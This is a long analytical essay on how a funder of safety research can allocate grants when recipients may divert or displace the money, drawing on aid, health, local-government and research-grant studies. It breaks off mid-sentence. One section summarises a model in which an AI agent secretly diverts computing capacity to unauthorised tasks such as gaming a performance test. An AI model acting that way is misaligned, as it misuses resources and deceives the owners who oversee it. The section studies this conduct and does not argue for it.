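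For budgets up to $18 million, an equal split is best because neither share exceeds its recipient's ceiling. Between $18 million and $34 million, the recipient with the lower ceiling gets $9 million and the other gets the rest. Any money beyond $34 million is wasted on these two, so the funder should keep the excess or look for someone else to fund.

Under the best split of $30 million, neither recipient siphons anything, so an auditor would find clean accounts at both. If the funder rewarded the recipient with the lower ceiling for its honesty, it would lose every extra dollar to siphoning. The ruling elite in Bourguignon and Gunning's example, which pays the poor just enough to avoid a revolt, behaves in much the same way. The funder needs to know where the ceiling lies, but spending records from grants below the ceiling show only that it has not been reached.

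Estimating θ and applying the fixed-share rule would help only partly. If the funder somehow learned what the recipients had done with $15 million each, it would estimate pass-through rates of 60 and 100 percent. With these returns, the rule sets grants in the same proportion, at $11.25 million and $18.75 million. Total output would rise to 14.66, nearly two thirds of the possible gain. But the recipient with the lower ceiling would still spend $9 million, so its measured rate would rise to 80 percent and the rule would then increase its grant. With repeated updates, the grants would settle at about $12.5 million and $17.5 million, and the funder would lose $3.5 million to siphoning in each round.

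If the funder is unsure of the lower of the two recipients' ceilings, it should guess low. At the best split, a dollar above that ceiling achieves nothing, when it would have added 0.22 at the other recipient. A dollar below the ceiling loses 0.33 but adds 0.22 at the other recipient, a net loss of only 0.12. So if the lower ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between $6 million and $12 million, the best grant is about $8.3 million, even though the average ceiling is $9 million.

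### Recipients that take a fixed cut first

An institute that has to cover a deficit elsewhere may take a fixed cut of $10 million from its grant. If the grant is $x million, it spends $(x − 10) million on the funder's purpose when x is above 10, and nothing otherwise. Its marginal pass-through rate is zero for the first $10 million and 100 percent after that.

Consider a funder with two identical recipients of this kind, whose work it values at √y each. If the funder gives its whole budget of X million dollars to one recipient, it gets √(X − 10). If it splits the budget equally, it loses two cuts of $10 million and gets 2√((X − 20)/2) = √(2(X − 20)). The two options are equal at a budget of $30 million. The funder does better funding one recipient below that amount and both above it.

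| Budget ($ million) | Output if it funds one | Output if it funds both equally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 25 | 3.87 | 3.16 |
| 30 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 40 | 5.48 | 6.32 |
| 60 | 7.07 | 8.94 |

To find this answer, the funder has to compare different lists of grantees, as with teams that need a minimum size. Equalising marginal returns does not work, because an equal split always meets that condition once both grants exceed the cut. If there are more recipients of the same kind, a third becomes worth funding when the budget reaches $50 million, and a fourth at $70 million.

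The best policy can involve a lot of siphoning. With a budget of $100 million and enough identical recipients, the funder should give five of them $20 million each. Together they siphon off half the budget, and the output is 15.8. A single recipient would siphon off only a tenth, but because returns diminish, its output would be 9.5, or 40 percent less. A funder that judged its programme by how little money went missing would therefore support too few recipients. In general, if returns have a constant curvature R below 1, the best grant is roughly each recipient's cut divided by R, so the siphoned share of the whole budget is roughly R.

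To choose the number of grantees, the funder must know the size of the cut and how fast returns diminish. A funder who doesn't know about the cut can lose the whole budget. If it splits $25 million equally among three recipients who take such a cut, each gets about $8.3 million and siphons off all of it. Assuming a cut that does not exist does less harm. A funder with $25 million and two honest recipients would support only one and lose 29 percent of the possible output.

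### Three recipients with the same record

Suppose a recipient spends $10 million of a $20 million grant on its intended purpose. It could be any of the three kinds: it may always spend half the grant on that purpose, spend at most $10 million on it, or keep a fixed $10 million for itself. The three kinds would spend different amounts on the purpose only if the size of the grant changed.

| Grant ($ million) | Spent on the purpose: constant share | Ceiling | Fixed cut |
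|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

So even an accurate estimate of the average pass-through rate is not enough for the funder to decide whether to raise or lower the grant. The funder would have to know what the recipient did with grants of at least two different sizes, or know enough about the recipient's preferences to predict what it would do with them.

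To measure the effect of a wrong guess, suppose the funder has $40 million to divide between this doubtful recipient and one that spends every dollar as intended, and values the work of each at √y. The best grant to the doubtful recipient is $13.3 million if it keeps to a constant share, $10 million if it has a ceiling, and $25 million if it takes a fixed cut. The table shows the percentage of the best possible output that the funder loses with each grant.

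| Grant to the doubtful recipient ($ million) | Loss if constant share (%) | Loss if ceiling (%) | Loss if fixed cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 29.3 |
| 13.3 | 0 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| 15.5 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 18.6 | 0 |

The worst mistake is to treat a recipient that takes a fixed cut as if it had a ceiling, because the funder then reduces the grant to exactly the amount the recipient keeps. Assuming a constant share is safer than either of the other guesses and loses at most about 10 percent here.

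A funder can also hedge by choosing the grant with the highest expected output across the kinds of recipient. In the usual treatment of this problem, described in *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (2023), the leader (here, the funder) does not know the follower's type but knows how probable each type is. If the three kinds are equally likely, this grant is about $15.5 million. It is not the best grant for any one kind, but its loss is at most about 6 percent whichever kind the recipient is. With other numbers a different grant would be best, and a funder with no basis for the probabilities would still have to guess them.

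Formal work on aid often assumes this difficulty away. *Motivation and information in foreign aid* (King, 2026) distinguishes recipient leaders who follow their citizens' priorities, those who want good outcomes but define these for themselves, and those who care only about the money and contracts. In the model, the donor knows which kind it faces, and King leaves the case where it does not to future work. In the simplest version, the donor hands over control only if the leader's aims exactly match its own. In a version where leaders can carry out programmes more reliably than the donor could, a donor that cares about outcomes tolerates some difference in aims, which is one reason to fund a recipient that will not spend the money quite as intended.

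### Lobbying inside the recipient government

Economists have also modeled diversion as a result of the recipient's own politics. *Special Interest Politics and Aid Fungibility* (Lahiri and Raimondos-Møller, 2000) models a donor that gives aid for the poor and a government that can pass some of it to the rich. The rich lobby for this by offering the government political contributions that grow with the amount they receive. The government cares about both its citizens' welfare and the contributions, and the weight it gives the contributions, ρ, measures how corrupt it is.

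If the government moves a dollar of aid from the poor to the rich, it can collect about a dollar more in contributions, which is worth ρ to it, but it loses V′, the value of that dollar to the poor. It therefore moves money until V′ equals ρ, which fixes the income of the poor whatever the size of the aid budget. If the donor gives more, for example because it becomes richer or more altruistic, the whole increase goes to the rich, so the poor get a smaller share and end up no better off. Only a change in ρ affects the income of the poor, which falls if the government becomes more corrupt.

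This is the same case as the recipient with a ceiling, but here the ceiling has a political explanation. Lahiri and Raimondos-Møller remark in a footnote that a donor who moved first and foresaw all this would give nothing. That seems too strong. If the grant is small enough that a dollar is still worth more than ρ to the poor after they have received all of it, the model implies that the government passes everything on. A donor that knew the largest grant for which this holds could move first and give exactly that amount, as the funder did with its $9 million grant.

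Lahiri and Raimondos concentrate on the case where the government divides the aid first, knowing that the donor will respond. The donor gives less aid when the poor get a smaller share, which discourages diversion. The poor therefore get a larger share and more money than if both sides decided at the same time, and the donor spends less if its response is strong enough. The journal version, *Donor Strategy under the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Lahiri and Raimondos, 2004), derives a condition under which the donor reacts to diversion by cutting aid, and reports that both the donor and the target group then gain when the donor moves second.

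This result is of limited use to a safety funder for two reasons. In the 2000 paper, the donor cuts aid in response to diversion only if Rq is below 1, the same condition as in the fixed-share rule. Lahiri and Raimondos-Møller expect Rq to be below 1 for aid, but it may not be for an institute that depends on a single grant. The donor must also be able to see the share of aid that reaches the poor, whereas the funder here cannot see how recipients use its money.

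Moving first can still be better than ignoring how the recipient will react. In *Decentralised and Cooperative Aid Provision with Short-Term and Long-Term Aid*, an elite controls the recipient government and diverts resources from the poor. Donors who move first give less than donors who decide at the same time as the elite, and do better by their own standards. In the same model, "gullible" donors give generously and their aid is largely wasted, while "skeptical" donors give less. A funder that feels obliged to spend its whole budget every year risks being a gullible donor if its recipients have ceilings.

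### Aid to two transit countries

The closest published match to a funder dividing a fixed budget concerns border control. *Illegal Immigration, Foreign Aid, and the Transit Countries* (Djajić and Michael, 2015) models a rich country that wants to stop migrants from reaching its borders. The rich country divides a fixed amount of aid between two poorer neighbours that the migrants travel through. Each neighbour decides how to split its aid between immigration control and other border problems that matter more to it, such as drug trafficking or smuggling. Neither has money of its own for immigration control.

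As aid increases, a country spends a larger share of it on stopping migrants if the benefit of fighting smugglers falls off faster than the benefit of stopping migrants, and a smaller share if it falls off more slowly. The recipients with a fixed cut and with a ceiling are extreme cases. The recipient with a fixed cut has no use for siphoned money beyond the first $10 million, while the one with a ceiling always has a use for more.

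When the donor moves first, it accounts for how aid will change the share each country spends on migration control. If more aid would raise one country's share and lower the other's, the donor gives the first country more than it would if everyone decided at the same time. Both countries then spend a larger share on migration control, the first because it has more aid and the second because it has less. If both shares move in the same direction, Djajić and Michael find that the donor could shift aid toward either country.

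Suppose a funder divides $40 million equally between two invented recipients, one with a ceiling of $10 million and one with a fixed cut of $10 million, and values the work of each at √y. Both siphon half of their grants. A funder that takes these shares as given sees two equally good recipients and has no reason to change the split. A funder that foresees their responses gives $10 million to the recipient with the ceiling and $30 million to the other. Siphoning then falls from $20 million to $10 million, and output rises from 6.32 to 7.63.

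Djajić and Michael also let the two countries compete. Each commits to spending a certain share of its aid on migration control before the donor divides the money, knowing that a higher share will attract more aid. Both then spend more on migration control than when all three decide at the same time, and fewer migrants reach the donor's border. If the countries collude to maximise their joint welfare, they spend smaller shares than when they compete. Whether the donor does better under competition than by moving first depends on the model's parameter values.

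Competition works only if the donor can find out whether the countries keep their word. In the model, the donor knows how well border enforcement works and can deduce each country's share from the number of migrants who arrive through it. A safety funder rarely has such a measure, since a year without a discovery may mean that the recipient siphoned money or that the problem was hard. Recipients may also be unable to commit themselves. Hadjiyiannis, Hatzipanayotou and Michael (2013), in *Competition for environmental aid and aid fungibility*, study that case with two countries that receive aid to reduce pollution.

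### An AI agent that diverts computing power

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) applies similar reasoning inside a firm. In its model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The AI system, rather than an AI lab, diverts the resources. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, while the firm's owner wants all the capacity to go to useful work.

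The agent diverts nothing as long as a unit of capacity is worth more to it in useful work than in the unauthorised task. So an agent whose goals differ from the owner's may still behave exactly as the owner wants. But useful work has diminishing returns, so an agent with more capacity starts diverting at a weaker preference for the unauthorised task. With Pinter's illustrative values, doubling the capacity lowers this threshold by 43 percent. Even below the threshold, the agent may divert if it expects agents at other firms to do so, because their diversion makes a loss of business income more likely and useful work less rewarding.

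If useful work instead has constant returns, the agent aims to divert a fixed amount whatever its capacity. If its capacity is less than that amount, it diverts everything, like the recipient that takes a fixed cut. As with grants, the same preference for another use can lead the agent to divert nothing or everything at a small scale, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

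## Working out what a grant adds to the recipient's own spending

Most recipients have other income, so fungibility can greatly reduce what a grant adds. Suppose an organisation has a budget of $100 million and spends a tenth of it on safety. A funder gives it another $5 million, earmarked for safety. The organisation still wants to spend a tenth of its budget, now $105 million, on safety, which is $10.5 million. It spends the whole grant on safety and cuts its own contribution from $10 million to $5.5 million. Total safety spending rises by only $0.5 million, and the other $4.5 million in effect goes to other programmes.

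### When an earmark binds

An earmark stops the organisation from spending less on safety than the amount of the grant. This makes no difference if it wants to spend more than that anyway. Let B be the organisation's own budget, x the grant, and a the share of its total resources that it wants to spend on safety. Without the earmark it would spend a(B + x), so with the earmark it spends

e(x) = max{a(B + x), x}.

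The earmark binds when x is larger than a(B + x), or

x > aB/(1 − a).

With a budget of $100 million and a safety share of a tenth, the threshold is $10 million/0.9, or about $11.1 million. If the grant is $20 million, the organisation would like to spend $12 million on safety but must spend the whole grant on it. It therefore withdraws all of its own safety money, and safety spending totals $20 million.

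| Grant ($ million) | Total safety spending | Paid from its own money | Added by the grant | Average pass-through | Pass-through of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 75% | 100% |

*Buying Influence* (Hagen 2002) derives the same condition from a game in which a donor and a recipient government have fixed budgets and disagree about how to divide them between two goods. The donor changes the outcome only if its share of their combined money exceeds the share that the recipient would spend on the donor's favoured good anyway. In the example, a $5 million grant is under 5 percent of the combined money, and a $20 million grant is 17 percent. The order of moves does not matter in Hagen's game, although it did in the models of lobbying and border control.

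The threshold applies to the total earmarked for safety by all funders. If two funders each give the organisation $10 million, the first grant raises safety spending from $10 million to $11 million and the second raises it to $20 million. Neither funder can work out what its grant added without knowing about the other's.

The threshold is higher if the organisation can also divert part of the grant. If it can pass off $5 million of other costs as safety work, the earmark guarantees only x − 5, and the grant has to exceed $16.7 million before the earmark binds.

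### The pass-through rate of the next dollar

The allocation rule depends on the marginal pass-through rate, which is 10 percent when the grant is below the threshold and 100 percent when it is above. The organisation's accounts would show 100 percent in every row of the table, because the organisation always spends the whole grant on safety.

Above the threshold, the organisation behaves like the recipient that takes a fixed cut first. The cut here is the $10 million it used to spend on safety from its own funds. The average rate therefore understates what the next dollar adds, and small grants to several such organisations can again be a poor choice. Suppose a funder has $20 million for two of them and values the safety work of each at √e. If it gives them $10 million each, total output rises from 6.32 to 6.63. If it gives everything to one, output rises to 7.63, which is more than four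 times the gain. Funding only one remains better than splitting the money equally until the budget reaches about $58 million.

Below the threshold, the funder can infer the marginal rate from the recipient's budget only if the recipient always spends the same share on safety. Suppose three organisations each have $100 million and spend $10 million of it on safety. The first always spends a tenth of its money on safety, so a $5 million grant would add $0.5 million. The second covers $80 million of fixed costs and then puts half of what remains into safety, so the same grant would add $2.5 million. The third spends $10 million because its board insists on exactly that much, so the grant would add nothing.

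### Evidence from health aid

Some of the best evidence comes from Gavi, an alliance of donors that buys vaccines for poor countries. Countries with an income per head above $1,000 in 1998 did not at first qualify for its help. Countries just above and just below this line should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in vaccination rates at the line can be attributed to Gavi. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) reports almost no jump for hepatitis B or for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The vaccines for these diseases cost 10 to 30 cents per child, and many countries were already buying them. The published version, *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (2019), reports that Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75 percent of infants but raised vaccination rates by less than ten percentage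 points. Waste explains little of this gap, since countries used most of the doses to immunise children, according to the Center for Global Development, the think tank where the researchers worked. Near the income line, Gavi's doses had largely replaced doses that countries would have bought themselves.

The results suggest less displacement for two newer vaccines, against rotavirus and Hib (a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia). Some of the estimates are consistent with no displacement, but their statistical significance depends on the method. These vaccines cost several dollars per child, and few developing countries had introduced them before Gavi's support. Less displacement therefore fits the theory, since most countries had no spending on these vaccines to withdraw.

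These estimates all apply to countries near the eligibility cutoff, the richest that Gavi helped, and Dykstra and colleagues cannot rule out larger effects in the poorest. Gavi also supplied so much of the cheap vaccines that some countries would have had more doses than children if they had kept buying their own. Although Gavi gave vaccines rather than cash, recipients could still redirect their own money. A funder that gives equipment or computing time instead of cash should expect the same problem.

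Studies that compare many countries disagree about how much aid displaces governments' own health spending. Batniji and Bendavid (*Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, 2013) dispute a well-known estimate by Lu and colleagues that each additional dollar of aid cut this spending by at least 43 cents. They point out that the result does not hold when a small part of the data is removed. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (*More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, 2013), some of whom worked on the original estimate, stand by the finding of displacement but also call for better data. Federspiel and Borghi (*Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, 2026) found that in 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019, aid paid through the government was associated with modest reductions in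 the government's own health spending. Other changes in the same years could account for some of this correlation.

One reason for the disagreement is that some aid never enters the recipient's budget. If a study counts such aid as money the government received and subtracts it from government spending, it understates the government's own contribution. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated aid that enters the budget from aid that doesn't, for health and education, and found less displacement than many earlier studies had. Technical cooperation, which mostly stays off the budget, displaced little public spending at most. Several studies that Federspiel and Borghi review also found displacement only when aid went through the government. Paying an outside organisation to do the work may therefore reduce displacement, perhaps because the recipient finds it harder to anticipate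 the money and plan around it.

Displacement may also be hard to reverse. In *Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure*, Dieleman and Hanlon (2013) used 16 years of data from 119 countries to study increases and decreases in aid separately. They found that governments cut their own health spending when aid rose, by an estimated $153 billion between 1995 and 2010. They found no clear sign that governments restored the money when aid fell, but this estimate is so imprecise that its interval includes both no replacement and full replacement. A funder that ends a grant should not count on the recipient returning to its earlier level of spending.

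### Grants that stick where they land

Research on grants to local governments suggests that grants raise public spending by much more than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, a town should treat a grant like any other increase in its residents' wealth, spending a few cents of each dollar and returning the rest through tax cuts. Inman's (2008) review, *The Flypaper Effect*, reports that an extra dollar of residents' income raises local public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raises it by between 30 cents and a full dollar. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the grant money tends to stick with the government that receives it.

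Many early estimates are unreliable because governments that want to spend more on a service also tend to get larger grants for it. Inman describes Brian Knight's study of US highway grants, in which a simple comparison suggests that each grant dollar raises state highway spending by a full dollar. Knight then used only the differences in grants that came from legislators' seniority and party, which should not depend on how much a state wants roads. These results ruled out a full-dollar increase, but not a smaller flypaper effect.

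Other studies use changes in grants that the recipients did not cause. Nora Gordon studied US school districts whose federal aid changed because a new census had revised the number of poor children. School spending rose by a dollar per dollar of aid in the first year, but after three years most of the gain had disappeared because districts had cut local taxes. Matz Dahlberg and colleagues used a Swedish rule that gives extra aid to municipalities that have lost more than 2 percent of their residents through out-migration over ten years. Municipalities just past this threshold spent all the extra aid and did not cut taxes, and the effect lasted.

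*On the Effects of Intergovernmental Grants* (Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2022) surveys later work and reports a similar spread. David Card and Abigail Payne found that US school districts spent 50 to 65 cents of each additional dollar of state aid, while Byron Lutz found less than 20 cents in New Hampshire. The review *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* attributes the flypaper effect to statistical problems, while Inman regards it as a real result of politics. Lago and colleagues note that several recent studies find the effect even with better methods.

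The estimates probably differ partly because the grants differ. Inman notes that some studies wrongly treated matching grants, which make a service cheaper for the recipient, as fixed sums. Timing also matters, because a safety funder that checked after one year might see its whole grant added to the budget, as in Gordon's schools, and miss the later withdrawal of other funding. The recipient's size may matter too. Inman cites a study of New York schools in which large districts spent all of the extra aid, while small ones treated it much like extra income.

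I would be cautious about applying these numbers to safety grants. They measure whether money stays in public spending or goes back to taxpayers, whereas a research institute would move it between programmes. The closest comparison in Inman's review is Monica Singhal's study of US states that received money from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry. The states spent only about 20 cents of each dollar on tobacco control, though that is far more than they would have spent from an equal rise in residents' income.

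Recipients can also have good reasons to move money. *Aid diversion and the impact of Development Assistance for Health* (Lordemus, 2018) models a local government that knows who needs care most and a donor that does not. If the donor earmarks aid for the wrong group, the local government spends more of its own money on the neediest group. Earmarked aid therefore raises local spending more than unrestricted aid does, but unrestricted aid helps the neediest more. An institute that knows which tests matter most may likewise improve on the funder's plan.

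### Funding work the recipient would not fund

The Gavi results suggest paying for work that the recipient would never pay for itself. To do this, the funder needs to know what the recipient would do without the grant, including in later years. An institute can pay for its favourite projects itself and present others it had also planned as unaffordable. It can also cut similar work. For example, it may spend less on its existing safety tests if a funder pays for a new kind. Dykstra and colleagues mention a field experiment in which recipients did this, moving money within a broad sector but not out of it. Such shifts matter less to a funder that wants more safety work in general than to one that wants a particular test.

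A funder can also make the grant large enough for the earmark to have an effect. To do this, it has to know the recipient's own budget and how much of any extra money the recipient would spend on safety. It must also check that the grant goes to safety, because the recipient can get round the earmark by charging other costs to the grant. This remedy is expensive when the recipient is large. A company that has $10 billion and wants to spend 1 percent of its money on safety would need a grant of more than $101 million. The threshold also rises as the recipient grows. If the organisation in the first example doubled its own budget to $200 million, it would spend $20 million on safety without help, and the $20 million grant would add only $2 million.

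### Matching what the recipient spends

A matching grant pays a set amount for each dollar that the recipient spends on the purpose. Suppose the funder adds 50 cents to every dollar that the organisation spends on safety. If the organisation has logarithmic preferences, and so spends a constant share of its budget on safety, it keeps spending $10 million of its own, the funder pays $5 million, and the total is $15 million. The same $5 million given as a plain earmarked grant brought the total to only $10.5 million. Matching raises the total more because the organisation loses 50 cents of the funder's money for every dollar of its own that it withdraws.

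How much a grant adds depends on how the recipient responds to a lower price. An organisation that wants exactly $10 million of safety work, whatever the price, would cut its own spending to $6.7 million and let the funder pay the rest, so the grant would add no safety work.

A funder with a fixed budget has to cap the match, which can remove the incentive to spend more. Suppose it matches dollar for dollar up to $5 million. The first organisation already spends enough to collect the whole sum, so the match has the same effect as the plain grant, and safety spending rises to $10.5 million. The funder could instead match only what the organisation spends above its previous $10 million. The organisation would then raise its own safety spending to $14.5 million and the funder would add $4.5 million, for a total of $19 million.

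A matching funder has to observe how much of the recipient's own money goes to safety research, whereas a funder that earmarks a grant only has to check how the grant is spent. The recipient can inflate its reported spending by relabelling other work as safety research or by counting another funder's grant as its own contribution. If the funder matches only spending above a baseline, the recipient can gain by cutting its spending before the baseline is measured.

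Matching can also attract recipients that would have paid for the service anyway. Inman describes a model by Howard Chernick in which local governments compete for grants by offering to pay part of the cost, and those that value the service most win. Evidence from a US water and sewer programme supports the model. But the governments that value a service most may also be the most likely to pay for it without help. Gavi instead requires countries leaving its support to pay an increasing share of their vaccine costs until they pay for everything, according to the Center for Global Development. This reduces what Gavi pays for vaccines that countries would have bought anyway, though it does not recover what those countries have already saved.

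### Protecting what the recipient already spends

Under a maintenance-of-effort rule, a recipient may keep the grant only if its own spending on the purpose stays at or above an earlier level. The organisation in the example would have to keep spending its $10 million, so a $5 million grant would bring the total to $15 million. US law similarly requires certain federal education funds to supplement other money, not replace it.

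The funder has to observe the recipient's own spending before and after the grant, and even accurate figures may not show how much the grant added. If the organisation's budget grows to $150 million, it would spend $15 million on safety without the grant. With the $5 million grant it would spend $15.5 million, which satisfies the old rule even though the grant adds only $0.5 million. The recipient can also relabel other work as safety, as it can under matching.

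Jaag (2026), in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy*, works out what such rules can achieve when several donors give to the same public authority. The rule in this model lets the authority withdraw part of its own money when a gift arrives. If it spent q₀ on a service before and a donor gives d, its own spending g must satisfy

g ≥ q₀ − (1 − s)d,

where s is a protection rate between 0 and 1. Total spending on the service is then at least q₀ + sd. With s = 1, the authority has to keep up all of its earlier spending. With s = 0, it may withdraw a dollar for every dollar it receives.

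The protection rate, s, determines the price of additional service. In the version with a single service, the authority values money for other uses at a constant rate, so it withdraws as much as the rule allows. A gift of d then adds exactly sd to the service, and the donor pays 1/s dollars for each additional dollar of service. The price is $2 at a protection rate of 50 percent and $4 at 25 percent, so a minimum protection rate caps the price. By the same measure, when the earmark does not bind, a donor to the organisation that spends a tenth of its money on safety pays $10 for each additional dollar of safety work.

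With several services, this price doesn't describe everything a donor gets. In Jaag's example, an authority spends $30 million equally on three services. One donor gives $5 million to the first service and another gives $1 million to the second. If no rule limits how the authority spends its own money, it divides the total equally, so each service gets $12 million. The second service gains $2 million from a gift of $1 million because the authority moves some of its own money out of the first. If the authority has to keep up its earlier spending on both, the first service gets $15 million and the second gets $11 million. The second gift then adds its full value, but the service it funds gets $1 million less than it would without the rule.

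Jaag shows that no protection rate up to 100 percent can prevent such a loss once a rule changes the authority's spending at all. Preventing it would require the second donor to give more, or the authority to spend more on the service than it did before. If the second gift were $4 million, a suitable choice of rates could raise spending on one or both services without lowering it on either, by taking money from the third. So a safety funder should ask what protection other donors have demanded, because their rules may divert money from its own project.

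The model assumes that everyone can observe the authority's preferences and how much each donor could give, that commitments are enforceable, and that agreements cost nothing to make. It also fixes the authority's total budget and its earlier spending on each service before anyone offers an agreement. Jaag acknowledges that strategic changes to that earlier spending could alter the results. Suppose the organisation with $100 million expects a rule with full protection and cuts its safety spending from $10 million to $6 million before the funder records the baseline. A grant of $5 million then guarantees total safety spending of $11 million, only $0.5 million more than the same grant would achieve with no rule.

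## Estimating diversion that nobody reports

A recipient that diverts money will not report it, so a funder that wants to estimate θ has to look beyond the recipient's accounts. The funder can check records that others keep, look for traces of the missing money, or ask recipients to admit misuse anonymously. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on foreign aid and public spending, and their estimates of the diverted share range from a few percent to nearly all of the money.

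### Comparing money sent with money received

A public expenditure tracking survey compares the amount a government sends with the amount that arrives. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) used one to study a grant that Uganda's government paid for each primary school pupil to cover costs other than wages. The money went to district offices, which had to pass it on to the schools. In 1996 a survey team visited 250 of the country's roughly 8,500 government primary schools and collected their records for 1991 to 1995.

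On average, 13 percent of the money reached the schools. In a typical year, 73 percent of them received less than 5 percent of their grant, and only 10 percent received more than half. The average had risen to 22 percent by 1995. Official statistics did not show this. As Reinikka and Svensson explain in a later paper, the ministry paid out the grants regularly, and a World Bank analysis of the budget suggested that rich and poor families benefited about equally.

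The finding depends on the schools' own records, which a dishonest headteacher could have falsified. Reinikka and Svensson trusted them because the schools kept them for their own use, did not send them to any authority, and did not depend on them for future funding. Parents also provided most of the schools' income and demanded to see the accounts. Five schools had no records and dropped out of the sample, and another 60 had gaps. Those 60 tended to be smaller than the rest but were about as well off and as well staffed. Cheque records showed that the government had released the money, and the districts' books confirmed its arrival, but the districts had no reliable records of what they then gave to each school.

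What Reinikka and Svensson heard during the survey suggested that much of the missing money paid for local politics, including larger allowances for councillors. They found no sign of higher spending on other public services, which officials might have considered more urgent.

Tracking shows only whether money arrived. A school could have wasted its grant, or parents could have reduced their own contributions when it came, so the share received is usually an upper limit on θ. The method also works only if someone at the receiving end keeps honest records and gains nothing from the diversion. A funder that pays a university for the work of one laboratory can ask the laboratory what it received, but if an institute both receives and spends the grant, the funder may have no independent party to ask.

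### Following money into offshore accounts

Diverted money may leave a trace where it ends up, such as in foreign bank deposits. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compares the World Bank's quarterly payments to the 22 countries most dependent on its aid with the deposits that residents of those countries held abroad between 1990 and 2010. It separates deposits in 17 havens where the law protects secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from those in 28 other financial centres, such as Germany and France. It tests whether a country's deposits grew unusually fast in quarters when the country received unusually large amounts of aid, after allowing for economic growth and worldwide trends.

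Aid worth 1 percent of a country's GDP coincided with a 3.4 percent rise in its haven deposits in the same quarter. Its deposits in non-haven centres did not change significantly. Haven deposits averaged about 2.2 percent of GDP, so the rise came to about 0.075 percent of GDP. That is 7.5 percent of the aid for the average country, and about 5 percent for the average dollar of aid. The amount is less certain than the timing. When Andersen and colleagues estimated the leakage rate in a single step, they got about 9 percent with a standard error of 6 points, so they could not rule out zero.

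The data do not show who owned the accounts, so Andersen and colleagues had to test other explanations. A war or a financial crisis could attract aid and drive private money abroad at the same time. But deposits did not rise in the quarters before the aid arrived, and the result held when they left out periods with wars, coups, natural disasters or financial crises. It also held when they used only the part of each payment predictable from earlier commitments, and it did not weaken when they excluded periods in which governments changed their controls on moving money abroad.

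The flows might also have been honest earnings that local contractors moved to safety. If so, they should have been larger where local firms won more of the contracts and where the risk of expropriation was higher, but the estimated flows were smaller in both cases. The flows were also larger for projects that the Bank's evaluators later rated unsatisfactory, as one would expect if someone had taken the money. However, most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they make the contractor explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

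The method misses money that stays in the country, for example in property or luxury goods, and money in accounts that people hold through shell companies. Leaked records suggest that the shell company accounts matter, because aid worth 1 percent of GDP coincided with a 1.1 percent rise in the number of offshore companies linked to the country. The records do not show what these companies owned, so they cannot be used to add a dollar amount to the estimate.

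A leakage rate of 7.5 percent therefore does not mean that θ was 92.5 percent. The Ugandan districts kept most of the school grants, but money spent on councillors' allowances is very unlikely to have appeared in Swiss bank accounts. The estimate is also easy to exaggerate. Bourguignon and Platteau cite an earlier version of the study as evidence of "massive embezzlement", although Andersen and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of aid does not end up in foreign accounts.

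A safety funder could look for similar traces, such as a burst of hiring in an institute's commercial team soon after each grant payment. But Andersen and colleagues needed 21 years of quarterly data from 22 countries to detect their effect. An institute that receives one payment a year provides far too few observations to detect diversion, unless it diverts a great deal.

### Asking recipients about misuse

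For research grants, the evidence is mostly what scientists admit to. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who had dealt with the main public research funder in Flanders, with 704 usable responses. About 21 percent of those who answered as applicants reported regular improper use of funds at the end of a project, meaning they rated its frequency over the previous ten years at least 4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always).

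An older survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health produced higher figures. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* (Conix, De Block and Vaesen, 2021) reports that 27 percent of early-career scientists and 72 percent of mid-career scientists admitted to using funds improperly, such as by spending one project's money on another. The two surveys seem to have asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

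Conix, De Block and Vaesen call it an open secret that researchers who expect a surplus are tempted to spend it on something unrelated before the project ends. Universities may encourage this, since unspent money goes back to the funder. Such researchers resemble the recipient with a ceiling, so a smaller grant may be the remedy.

These samples are weak. The Flemish survey went by email to 1,748 people and by newsletter to an unknown number of others, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The questionnaire also presented the practices as questionable, which may have made people less willing to admit to them. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* that almost all the evidence on moral problems in competitive funding comes from surveys of convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach.

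Even a perfect sample would not reveal θ, because these surveys measure how many people divert money, not how much they divert. Suppose a fifth of grantees divert part of their grants. If they divert 5 percent, the average θ is 99 percent, and if they divert half, it is 90 percent. The surveys also count transfers between two projects as misuse, even when a safety funder would willingly fund both.

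Comparing documents can at least give an amount in dollars. Conix, De Block and Vaesen describe a search of US biomedical grants that found more than $20 million awarded between 2007 and 2011 to projects that already had funding. That amount was a small part of the total, but the researchers who did the search thought it was probably an underestimate because duplicates are hard to find.

### Turning the evidence into a range

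To estimate θ for a new recipient, the funder can start with what it knows about similar ones. This starting estimate is called a prior. Reinikka and Svensson list tracking results for five school funding programmes in Africa:

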